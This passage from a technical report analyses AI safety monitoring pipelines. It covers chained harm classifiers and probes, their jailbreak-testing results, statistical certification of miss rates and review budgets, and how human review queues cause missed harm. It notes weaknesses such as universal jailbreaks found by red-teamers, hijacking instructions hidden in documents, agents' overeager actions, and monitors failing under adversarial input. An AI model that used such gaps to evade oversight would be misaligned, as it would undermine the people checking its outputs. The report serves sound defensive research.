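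| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Attempts to break it | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single classifier with context | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in a chain | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

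The final design uses about 40 times less computing than the single classifier. The formula for a chain's computing use explains much of this reduction. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the chain uses about 0.055 of the computing needed to run its second classifier on everything, compared with 0.43 for the pair of classifiers. This is the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report between the last two designs. The earlier step, from the single classifier to the pair, reduced computing by a factor of 5.4, but a more efficient second classifier accounted for a factor of three and chaining for less than a factor of two.

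They tested the final design on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, without letting it affect users. Out of every 100,000 requests, about 5,500 reached the second stage, and the system would have refused 50. A first check can therefore escalate almost entirely harmless requests with little effect on users. For the earlier pair, they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

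For escalated conversations, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. These scores are log-odds, so zero means a 50% chance of harm and a positive score means a higher chance. If the probe gives +3 (about 95%) and the classifier gives −1 (about 27%), the combined score is +1.2 (about 77%), and a system with a cut-off of zero would refuse. If the second-stage classifier had made the decision alone, it would have released this conversation.

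On a set of recorded attacks, combining the probe with the small classifier worked much better than either alone, while combining two classifiers of different sizes helped only a little. The probe's and small classifier's scores were less correlated than the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the combination weights using the same attacks they tested on, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

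The evidence on robustness is less clear than the evidence on cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. None found a method that worked on all eight. But at the rate testers found weaknesses in the single classifier, 198,000 attempts would have turned up only one or two, so finding one doesn't show that the final design is stronger. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme eventually used automated tools and substantial effort to find methods that worked on every question against the pair of classifiers.

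A chain also has more software that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let harmful requests through, no matter how good the classifiers were.

### How many checks to chain

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested whether longer chains are better, using eight language models and five sets of questions. Chains of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

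The explanation is that a low confidence score often means that a question is hard for every model, so the later ones get it wrong too. Bouchard derives a formula for the accuracy gained by escalating the lowest-scoring cases instead of random ones, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models it is

p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½)

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score when used to predict whether the first model is right, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same score when used to predict whether the second model is right. Suppose the models are right 70% and 80% of the time and A₁ is 0.8. If the score has no bearing on the second model's success, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If it predicts the second model's success fairly well, with A₂ at 0.7, the gain falls to 3.1 points.

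In simulations where scores reflected only the current model's correctness and had an AUROC of 0.9, a third model helped on four of the five sets. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty. The tasks were question answering, so the figures may not carry over to monitoring, but the explanation probably does. It suggests that an extra check is most useful when it has information the earlier ones lacked, such as the record of a whole session instead of a single action.

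In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built a cascade inside a single probe. It starts with a weighted sum of the model's activations and adds terms for combinations of activations only if the score is still uncertain. The cascade often matched the full probe with little more computation than the weighted sum alone. However, the full probe was only slightly better than the weighted sum. On one model, their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 88.9% and 88.0%. In a chain that ends with a language model, the probe already accounts for a negligible share of the computation, so the cascade would save little.

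Direct routing, the alternative to a longer chain, chooses one check for each output at the start. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In its example, the first classifier costs nothing, and the second and third each cost 0.05, measured in errors. Using the third classifier costs a direct router 0.05 but costs a cascade 0.10, because the cascade has to run the second one first. The cascade's best rule therefore compares stopping now with the expected cost of everything that may follow, and it sends fewer cases to the third classifier than the router does.

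Long cascades may also be harder to train. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than optimal a system can be when its training is imperfect. With two labels, the limit is proportional to T for a direct router and to 2^(T−1) for a cascade, where T is the number of classifiers. Both factors are 2 with two classifiers, but with five they are 5 and 16. The cascade's limit assumes the worst case, where every decision to stop or continue is a near tie, and it is lower when the decisions are clearer.

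Mahmood (2026) also favours direct routing in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, which studies a provider with a standard model and a slower reasoning model. In nearly all cases, the provider did best by choosing one model and never escalating. That result depends on users losing patience when the first model fails, which is less of a concern for a monitor running in the background.

For a monitor, a middle check saves money if the share of outputs it settles is larger than its cost divided by the cost of the next check. If a language-model call costs one cent and a human review costs one dollar, the calls save money when they settle more than 1% of the outputs. In band A, however, one output in five is harmful. A language model that cleared a tenth of the harmful ones would keep 10 a day from reaching the reviewers, who would have caught eight of them. At $200 for each missed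 harm, that would lose $1,600 a day. Having people review the whole band costs only $500 a day, so band A should go straight to the reviewers.

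## Certifying a miss rate or a budget from labelled outputs

An operator can only estimate deferral rates and miss rates from a sample, and a threshold that does well on the sample may have done so by chance. Pona and colleagues measured how often this happens with a two-model monitor that they wanted to be at least 80% accurate. In each of 500 random splits of the data, they chose the threshold that was cheapest to run among those that met the target on the calibration set. On fresh data, accuracy fell below 80% in 43.6% of the trials. When they accepted only thresholds that passed a statistical test, it fell below 80% in 5.6%. No threshold passed in about a third of the trials, and those that did pass were more expensive to run because they sent 45% of inputs to the larger model on average, compared with 21% without the test.

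### What a certificate can promise

A statistical certificate gives a limit on a rate and a limit on how often the certifying procedure fails. For a monitor, the rate is usually one of three.

| Certified statement | Labels the operator needs | What it permits in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The system defers at most 2.4% of outputs | None | An average of 2,400 deferrals a day |
| At most 0.1% of outputs released without review are harmful (selective risk) | Harm labels for a sample of released outputs | 98 unreviewed harmful outputs a day |
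| At most 5% of harmful outputs never go to review (1 − d) | A sample of harmful outputs | 10 unreviewed harmful outputs a day |

The 0.1% limit looks much stricter than the 5% limit, but it permits nearly ten times as many harmful outputs.

Certificates also differ in strength. Suppose many operators each draw a calibration set and use it to set a threshold. If their procedure controls the average miss rate at 5%, the average across operators is at most 5%, but some may miss 10%. If it controls the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence, no more than about one operator in 20 has a miss rate above 5%.

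Both guarantees apply to the stream as a whole, not to each output. A monitor with a 5% miss rate might miss half the cases of one kind of harm that makes up a tenth of the total, while catching all the other harms.

### Certifying the review budget

The budget is the easiest to certify, because the operator only has to count how many outputs in a sample score above the threshold. Suppose the operator in the running example has chosen a threshold and wants 90% confidence that it defers at most 2.4% of traffic. If the true rate were exactly 2.4%, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain 240 deferrals on average, and about 220 or fewer only 10% of the time. If the operator certifies the threshold only when the count is about 220 or lower, they will approve an over-budget threshold at most 10% of the time.

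The threshold in the running example defers 2% of outputs, so it would pass this test about 93% of the time. With a sample of only 1,000 outputs, the test would allow at most 17 deferrals, and the threshold would pass only about 30% of the time. Scoring unlabelled outputs takes little compute, so there is little reason to use a small sample.

The certificate limits only the average, so a threshold that defers exactly 2.4% of outputs on average would send reviewers more than 2,400 outputs on about half of all days.

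### Guaranteed-risk selection

Operators usually want to use the same data to choose the threshold and to certify it. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure for this called selection with guaranteed risk, which certifies selective risk. The operator sets a target error rate and an allowed chance of failure, δ, and supplies a classifier, a confidence score and a labelled sample.

The procedure sorts the sample by confidence and tries the threshold in the middle. It counts the cases above the threshold and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate were at this limit, a sample would have so few errors only with a small, fixed probability. If the limit is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, so that the classifier decides more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 labelled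 cases need 13 steps. Any step could give a misleadingly low limit, so the fixed probability for each step is a thirteenth of δ.

The procedure assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It doesn't require a good confidence score, but with a poor one the final limit can be far from the target. In each of six tests on a standard set of small photographs, with targets from 1% to 6%, the error on fresh images was below the target. At the 1% target, the classifier still classified more than 78% of the images.

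Harm in the running example is too rare for this to work well. Suppose the operator labels 5,000 random outputs, 4,900 of them fall below the deferral threshold, and by luck none of those is harmful. At 95% confidence, the procedure can then certify only that the selective risk is at most about 0.11%. That would still allow about 110 unreviewed harmful outputs a day, more than half of all the harmful outputs.

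### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The method can certify almost any error rate, including a deferral rate or a miss rate. Pona and colleagues used it in the trials above.

The operator lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set. For each threshold, the starting hypothesis is that its true rate is above the limit. The operator calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, so the operator rejects it and certifies the threshold.

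Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method needs a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each one has to pass at 99.95%. Alternatively, the operator can fix an order in advance, test each threshold at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. For a miss rate, the natural order begins with the threshold that defers the most outputs, because it leaves the fewest harmful outputs without a slower check. Testing in a fixed order usually certifies more thresholds than dividing δ.

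With the stated confidence, all the certified thresholds meet the limit simultaneously. The operator may therefore use the same data to pick the one that is cheapest to run.

Learn-then-Test can also certify two limits at once. If the operator wants at most 2.4% of outputs deferred and at most 30% of harm unsent, the method computes a p-value for each limit at each threshold and uses the larger of the two. It may certify no threshold, either because none meets both limits or because the sample is too small to show that one does.

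### How many harmful cases a miss rate needs

Only harmful outputs count towards a miss rate. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmful outputs are not sent to review. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance that a threshold would send all of n harmful cases to review would be 0.95ⁿ. The operator therefore needs 59 harmful cases with no miss, because 59 is the smallest n for which this chance is below 5% (it is 4.85%). If one case is missed, the operator needs 93 in total.

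These are minimums, and a good system can easily fail with so few cases. A threshold that left 1% of harmful cases unsent would get through 59 harmful cases without a miss only 55% of the time. With 93 cases and one miss allowed, it would pass 76% of the time. Correcting for many thresholds raises the minimum further, to 149 harmful cases with no miss for 100 candidate thresholds under the simple correction.

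In the running example, one output in 500 is harmful, so the operator would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find 59 harmful ones. At 400 spare reviews a day, this would take about 75 days. The operator can't use labels from the normal review queue instead, because they cover only deferred outputs.

Even then, the operator could not certify 5%, because the threshold in the example actually leaves 25% of harmful outputs unsent. A typical sample of 60 harmful cases would contain 15 unsent ones, giving an upper limit of about 36% on the unsent share. To have an even chance of certifying 30%, the operator would need around 230 harmful cases, which means labelling about 115,000 outputs. To cut the unsent share to 5%, the service would have to defer bands A, B and C and about half of band D. That is 55,000 outputs a day, about 23 times what the reviewers can handle.

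Published tests of monitors are often smaller than this. Auto mode missed about nine of 52 real cases, for which the usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 8.2% to 30.3% for the miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for its certificates. Even with no misses, 52 cases would have been too few to certify a miss rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence. Ten times as many cases with the same share of misses would narrow the interval to about 14% to 21%.

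### Conformal risk control

An operator who is satisfied with control of the average needs far fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious threshold that meets a slightly tightened target on the calibration set. For a miss rate, with k misses among n harmful cases and a target α, the condition is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful output as a miss, which is the worst case. Nineteen harmful cases with no misses are enough to meet a 5% target. With 59 cases, the rule allows two misses, while the test at 95% confidence allows none.

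A guarantee that covers only the average miss rate is too weak for an operator who sets a threshold once and uses it for months. Suppose the operator has 19 harmful cases and sets the threshold just low enough to send all of them to review. If scores vary continuously, the true miss rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% for 38% of them and 10% for 14%. The operator has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it gave a high miss rate. Controlling the average makes more sense for a service that often sets new thresholds with new data, since its high and low miss rates then balance out.

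The original experiments showed the same spread. The test on images of growths in the gut used 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target for the share of the growth that the model failed to mark. Over 1,000 random splits, the measured share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were probably above 10%. Some of that spread came from the limited number of test images.

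Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is slightly weaker than assuming independence. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The share of harm never sent to review meets this last condition, because a more cautious threshold only adds to the outputs sent to review.

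Selective risk, the share of released outputs that are harmful, can rise as a system becomes more cautious. Suppose a system releases 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, and a more cautious threshold defers 100 of the harmless ones. Selective risk then rises from 1% to 1.1%. For losses that can rise like this, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount. One remedy is to replace each case's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it makes the system needlessly cautious unless the loss seldom rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability rather than on the loss never rising, and uses this to cover a wider range of losses. Stability here means roughly that one more calibration case barely changes the chosen threshold.

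### Certifying several quantities together

Yu and Liu designed SCoRC, a procedure that certifies selective risk, coverage and usefulness in a single statement. Usefulness is the value of the cases the system decides minus the cost of those it defers. The operator sets a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, and the procedure returns the certified setting with the highest guaranteed usefulness.

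The procedure uses three separate datasets. The first is used to train the classifier, the second to fix the list of candidate settings and the limits, and the third, which is used only once, to certify them. If no setting meets the limits, the procedure reports that the problem is infeasible.

The certification set must contain at least

32 × ln(32m/δ) ÷ minimum coverage

cases, where m is the number of candidate settings. With 100 settings, 95% confidence and a minimum coverage of 97.6%, this is only about 360. But that number is a precondition and doesn't ensure that anything will pass. For the threshold in the running example, whose selective risk is 0.051%, the procedure's formulas imply that certifying a limit of 0.1% would typically take about 140,000 labelled outputs.

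SCoRC adapts to how much losses vary in the data, while a simpler method allows for the widest possible variation. On one set of segmented images, the highest coverage SCoRC could certify was 22 percentage points above the simpler method's. On another, the simpler method did better. All the experiments used images, and the theory does not cover data that change over time.

### Certificates for language-model outputs

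Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both kinds of control to text that a model is still writing. Their monitor scores the text after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They count the whole output as one calibration case, because a text scored 50 times has 50 chances to trigger a false alarm.

The tests used mathematics problems and conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful answers from a model. The monitors based on a single threshold stayed within the limit set on false alarms. How much harm they caught depended on the score they used. They caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one data set with a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another with a general-purpose safety classifier.

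They also certified a maximum rate of missed detections, using only the unsafe calibration cases, and knew of no earlier language-model monitor with such a guarantee. The limit held in tests on the mathematics problems, but strict limits caused many false alarms. A certificate based on a weak score is still valid, but the system must flag far more outputs to meet the limit. *C-SafeGen* (2026) also checks text as it streams, one claim at a time. It can calculate a risk limit for given settings, or find settings that meet a given limit.

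Some monitors have no score to set a threshold on. Jawad and colleagues studied language models that simply answer "block" or "allow", which an operator controls mainly through the wording of the instructions. Their simpler method generates 20 versions of the instructions, tests each on labelled attacks with a correction for the 20 attempts, and chooses the certified version that blocks the fewest harmless requests. It found no certifiable version in four of 12 settings, while a second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, found one in every setting. Whenever either method certified a version, that version's miss rate on new attacks was within the target.

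Stricter targets reduced usefulness. In one test, some documents contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the second method let 86% of harmless documents through when the limit on missed attacks was 30%, but only 58% when the limit was 10%.

### Using synthetic and red-team cases

Because random sampling finds few harmful outputs, developers often write harmful cases themselves or collect them from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers can then test a monitor on a thousand harmful cases without reading half a million ordinary outputs.

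The certificate covers the mix of cases in the test, which may differ from the harm the service actually produces. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, which supports an upper limit of about 7% with 95% confidence, compared with 28% for the 52 real overeager actions. But the 7% limit applies only to leaks like those Anthropic generated. If real leaks are subtler, the true miss rate could be much higher, and testing another 9,000 cases generated the same way would not show this.

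Suppose half the harmful cases in a test set are direct requests for malware, of which the monitor misses 1%, and half are requests disguised as ordinary programming work, of which it misses 9%, for an average of 5%. If nine in ten real cases are disguised, the monitor will miss 8.2% of them overall. An operator can correct for this by certifying each kind separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is in practice. Estimating those weights requires a sample of real harmful cases, but a rough estimate of the mix needs fewer cases than a tight limit on the miss rate. The weighted result still leaves out any kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

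### When the assumptions fail

A certificate applies only to traffic like that in the calibration set. Suppose an operator certifies that at most 5% of harmful outputs go unsent, and a new kind of attack then grows to 10% of harmful outputs. If the fast score always ranks these attacks too low to be sent, the unsent share can rise to 14.5%. Updating the monitored model can have a similar effect, since the new model may fail in different ways. If the operator knows how the mix has changed, conformal risk control can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common, but it can't do this for a kind of harm that is missing from the calibration set.

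*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about the data distribution. It works by adjusting a system after each observed loss. This makes it hard to use for missed harm when only some outputs are checked, because harm in the unchecked outputs may go unobserved.

Repeated tuning on the same labels also weakens a certificate. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the fast score, each of which truly leaves 6% of harm unsent, and tests every version on the same 59 harmful cases. Each version has a 2.6% chance of missing none of them. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be wrongly certified as missing no more than 5%. The team could test one final version on fresh cases, or correct for all 20 attempts, which raises the minimum from 59 harmful cases without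 a miss to 117.

Extending a failed test causes the same problem. If one of 59 cases goes unsent and the operator then labels 34 more to reach 93, the chance of wrongly certifying a 5% rate rises from 5% to about 7.5%. The operator has to fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks. Jawad and colleagues' second method restricts what each test reveals about the certification data, usually to whether those data support a limit already calculated from the training data. It stops once it has used up its allowance for disagreements.

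The calculations also assume that calibration cases are independent. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the budget test come from 200 agent sessions with 50 outputs each, and the system always defers or releases each session as a whole. The sample then contains only 200 independent observations, and the operator could certify the 2.4% budget with 90% confidence only if the system deferred at most one session. The operator should therefore draw outputs from many sessions.

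Labelling mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If a random sample of 30,000 outputs contains 60 harmful ones and the labellers recognise 80% of the harm, they will find about 48. The certificate covers only the harm they can recognise. If the fast score also ranks all the unrecognised harm low, a certified miss rate of 5% is compatible with a true miss rate of 24%.

Labellers can also mark harmless outputs as harmful. If they do this for 1% of harmless outputs, they will add about 300 false cases to the 48 real ones. Most of the false cases will have low scores, so they will look like misses and the threshold will fail the test. A second, independent check of the roughly 350 flagged outputs would remove most of the false cases with little extra work.

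Finally, a certificate does not cover outputs influenced by someone trying to get past the monitor, because that person looks for cases the calibration set does not represent.

### What a certificate for routing leaves out

The miss-rate calculations above cover only d in the miss-rate formula and leave out time-outs and reviewers' mistakes. Suppose an operator certifies that at most 5% of harmful outputs are not sent to review, so d is at least 0.95. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful outputs they see, the service can still miss 24% of all harmful outputs. If a tenth of the harmful outputs sent to review also time out, it can miss nearly 32%.

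The operator can certify each part separately and combine the results, but the chances of failure add up. For 95% confidence overall, two parts each need 97.5%. At that level, certifying d takes 72 harmful cases, all sent for review. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 test cases, the operator can certify a catch rate of about 71%. Together, these two results limit the miss rate to 33% if nothing times out. The time-out rate is harder to certify from a random sample because time-outs cluster in busy periods and are not independent.

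Testing the whole path is often simpler. The operator sends known harmful cases through the fast score, the queue and the reviewers, and counts how many take effect. In the running example, about 40 of 100 representative cases would take effect, which would support an upper limit of 49% on that rate with 95% confidence. The test cases have to arrive throughout the day and wait in the same queue as real outputs, or the result will leave out the delays real outputs face.

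## How waiting time turns into missed harm

The 40% miss rate in the running example assumes that a reviewer reaches every deferred output in time. Now suppose a review must begin within 10 minutes. If it hasn't begun by then, the system releases the output but keeps its place in the queue for a late review. A harmful output released this way counts as missed.

About 4% of deferred outputs miss the deadline, even though the team can finish 100 reviews an hour and receives only 83.3 on average. A small rise in deferrals makes that share much larger.

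### Why a queue grows near capacity

At 83.3 deferrals an hour, an output reaches the reviewers every 43 seconds on average, but several may arrive together and then none for minutes. Reviewers can't use idle time to get ahead, so each burst creates a backlog, which they can clear only with the capacity that new arrivals leave over. At this rate they have 16.7 reviews an hour to spare, and a backlog of 10 outputs takes about 36 minutes to clear. At 95 deferrals an hour they have 5 to spare, and the same backlog takes two hours, during which more bursts arrive.

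Queueing theory describes this with a few quantities. The arrival rate λ is the number of outputs deferred per hour, and the service rate μ is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour. With c reviewers, utilisation is λ/(cμ), the share of time that the average reviewer is busy. The Erlang C formula, which *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) sets out, gives the chance C that a new arrival finds every reviewer busy and has to wait:

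C = T/(S + T)

Here a is λ/μ, S is the sum of aⁿ/n! for n from 0 to c − 1, and T is aᶜ/c! divided by (1 − utilisation). The average wait, counting outputs that don't wait at all, is C divided by the spare capacity, cμ − λ. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) also derives the share of arrivals that wait longer than a time t:

C × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

The formulas assume that outputs arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. They also assume that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. With an average of 3 minutes, about 28% of reviews would take less than a minute and about 4% would take more than 10. With a single reviewer, this variation makes the average wait twice as long as it would be if every review took exactly 3 minutes.

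Hospital records fit these assumptions fairly well. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found that the gaps between scans on a given day closely followed the random pattern, as did reading times for most kinds of scan. The fit was weaker for scans showing the disease under study, and each radiologist had read few of those. The assumptions may fit a monitor less well, because one attacker can produce many suspicious outputs within minutes.

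### The running example with a 10-minute deadline

The table covers the usual load and a higher one. At the higher load, the operator has lowered the threshold to use more of the team's time, which adds 280 deferrals a day from band C. The deadline is 10 minutes, and reviewers take outputs in the order they arrive.

| Step | 83.3 deferrals an hour | 95 deferrals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 83.3% | 95% |
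| a = λ/μ | 4.17 | 4.75 |
| S | 38.5 | 56.1 |
| T | 62.8 | 403.0 |
| Chance of waiting, C | 62% | 88% |
| Average wait | 2.2 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| e^(−spare capacity/6) | 0.062 | 0.435 |
| Share waiting over 10 minutes | 3.9% | 38.1% |
| Harmful outputs deferred a day | 150 | 151 |
| Harmful outputs that time out | 6 | 58 |
| Harmful outputs stopped (80% of the rest) | 115 | 75 |
| Miss rate | 42.3% | 62.6% |

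The extra deferrals contain about one harmful output a day. They also lengthen the queue, which causes another 52 to time out, and the service misses about 41 more harmful outputs a day than before.

Sending too few outputs to review also lets harm through. In the next table, the service picks outputs to review from band A first, then from a random part of band B, then from band C.

| Deferrals an hour | Harm never sent for review | Deferrals that time out | Miss rate |
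|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | under 0.01% | 51% |
| 70 | 30% | 0.3% | 44% |
| 80 | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| 90 | 25% | 14% | 48% |
| 95 | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| 99 | 24% | 83% | 89% |

If the team reviews outputs in order of arrival, its lowest achievable miss rate is about 42%, at slightly over 80 deferrals an hour. The 400 spare reviews a day keep the queue short, so using them has a downside that didn't appear when waiting wasn't counted. If the operator used them all on band C and put those outputs in the same queue, utilisation would reach 100% and the queue would keep growing.

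Reviewers can still use the spare time for work without a deadline, such as checking a random sample of released outputs, if they start it only when no deferred output is waiting. Some deferred outputs would then wait for a reviewer to finish a sample check, but even if reviewers filled every idle minute this way, the share of deferred outputs that time out would rise only from 3.9% to 6.2%.

Small errors in estimating capacity matter as much as extra deferrals. If breaks and interruptions took 10% of reviewers' time, the team could finish 90 reviews an hour instead of 100. Modeled as slower reviewing, this loss would raise the share of late outputs at the usual load from 4% to 27%, and the miss rate to 56%. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the same problem at Facebook, where reviewers' productive hours often differ from their working hours.

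*QUEST* is a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its human review system before making them. It replays past reviewing jobs, with their arrival times, reviewing times and transfers between queues, against reviewers' actual schedules and skills. In one test, the researchers moved a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas, which raised the work there by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. The reviewers had 1,660 hours available, so utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Unused reviewing time fell by a factor of about eight, from 59 hours to 7, so the increase is close to what we would expect if waiting time were inversely proportional to spare capacity.

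### Meeting the daily budget and failing at every peak

The calculations so far assume the same average arrival rate at all hours. Suppose instead that the service defers 130 outputs an hour for eight busy hours and 60 an hour for the other sixteen. The total is still 2,000 a day, within the budget of 2,400.

During the busy hours the backlog grows by 30 outputs an hour. After 33 minutes it reaches about 17 outputs, which is 10 minutes' work for the team, and outputs that arrive after that are late. By the end of the busy period 240 outputs are waiting, and a new arrival waits 2.4 hours. The backlog then shrinks by 40 an hour, so outputs that arrive in the next five and a half hours are late too. Even ignoring random bursts, 65% of the day's deferrals miss the deadline. If harm is spread evenly among the day's deferrals, the miss rate is 79%.

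Daily totals would show reviewers busy 83% of the time and an empty queue at the end of the day, but not the hours when deferrals missed the deadline. An operator should therefore measure the share of deferrals that miss the deadline in each hour.

The same staff can do much better on a different schedule. Five reviewers around the clock work 120 hours a day, which is also enough for seven reviewers in the busy hours and four in the quiet ones. The Erlang formula, applied to each period separately, gives a late rate for deferrals of about 15% in the busy hours and 2% in the quiet ones, or roughly 9% overall. The miss rate would be about 45%.

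If the schedule can't change, the operator can limit deferrals during the busy hours. Suppose a higher threshold cuts deferrals from 130 an hour to 80, keeping all of band A and dropping 400 band B outputs a day. About 13 harmful outputs would go out without a review, but nearly everything in the queue would be reviewed in time, and the miss rate would be about 46% instead of 79%. An hourly limit still allows bursts within the hour, so a strict cap would allow about 17 deferrals in any 10 minutes, which is as many as the team can review in that time.

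The Erlang formula is also less reliable when arrival rates change. Makhijani and colleagues write that arrival and reviewing rates at Facebook change over time and that capacity isn't always in proportion to the work, so they simulate the queue. An operator can use the formula for a first estimate of staffing, then check that estimate by simulating the queue with a few weeks of real arrival times.

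### Reviewing the riskiest outputs first

Reviewers don't have to take outputs in order of arrival. Suppose they always take a waiting band A output first, but finish any review they have already started. Zuk and Kirszenblat (2023), in *Explicit Results for the Distributions of Queue Lengths*, call this a non-preemptive priority queue. Band A outputs then wait only for reviews in progress and for one another. With λ_A for band A's arrival rate, 20.8 an hour, the average waits are

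band A: C/(cμ − λ_A)

other outputs: band A's wait ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 95 deferrals an hour, band A's average wait falls from 10.5 minutes to 0.7 minutes (0.878/79.2 of an hour). The other outputs wait an average of 13.3 minutes, 20 times as long. The average over all outputs is still 10.5 minutes, because changing the order doesn't add reviewing time.

Almost no band A output now misses the deadline, while the late share of the others rises from 38% to about 45%. Because band A contains two thirds of the deferred harm, the service misses fewer harmful outputs overall, about 98 a day instead of 125, and the miss rate falls from 63% to 49%. Deferring fewer outputs would still be better.

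Some hospitals apply this idea in radiology, using software that flags scans likely to show an urgent condition and moves them up the reading list. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, models the effect. With one radiologist taking 10 minutes a scan, it reports that flagging saves each patient with the disease about 2 minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour at 80%. The second figure looks too high, because the average wait without flagging would be only 40 minutes at that load. Working through the paper's equations gives savings of about 3 minutes at 30% and 36 minutes at 80%, which still supports its conclusion that priority helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics.

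The later hospital study compared 11,252 scans from before and after one medical centre introduced software that flagged suspected blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to a first report for patients with clots fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The queueing model had predicted reductions of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. Three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% otherwise, based on the arrival and reading times that Thompson and colleagues report. This explains why flagging reduced waits so much more during working hours.

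The agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on an assumed number of radiologists. The researchers had no record of how many were available, and staff told them it was usually three or four. The predictions assume three. With four, the predicted saving in working hours would be close to zero, well below the observed one. The study also compared two different periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the observed saving. The prediction's sensitivity to one extra radiologist may explain why earlier studies of such software disagreed.

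Priority also stops working if too many outputs have it. In the hospital model, the saving grew as the software flagged more of the diseased scans, shrank as it also flagged more healthy ones, and disappeared when it flagged everything. A false alarm in a priority queue takes up a reviewer's time and delays every output behind it. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) therefore recommends considering the congestion a classifier's errors cause, as well as its accuracy, when choosing one.

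Strict priority can leave low-ranked outputs waiting indefinitely. Facebook's simulator tested a compromise that adds a term for time already spent waiting:

priority = chance that the job needs escalation + α × a function that rises with time in the queue

With a higher α, fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the urgent ones waited longer. In the same study, strictly ranking three groups of jobs prevented more harm for the same effort than reserving 40% of assignments for one group when reviewers were scarce. Reserving assignments did better when there were more reviewers.

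The best review order also depends on how harm builds up. The damage from a post grows with the number of people who see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) develops a priority rule for cases where that number is uncertain and doesn't rise smoothly. A post that is about to spread widely may need review before a more clearly harmful one that few people will read.

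### What to do with outputs that are already late

At 95 deferrals an hour, 38% of reviews begin on outputs that the system has already released. While reviewers work on those, outputs behind them in the queue pass the deadline too. The operator can avoid much of this by moving an output to the back of the queue when it passes the deadline, so that reviewers reach it only when nothing else is waiting.

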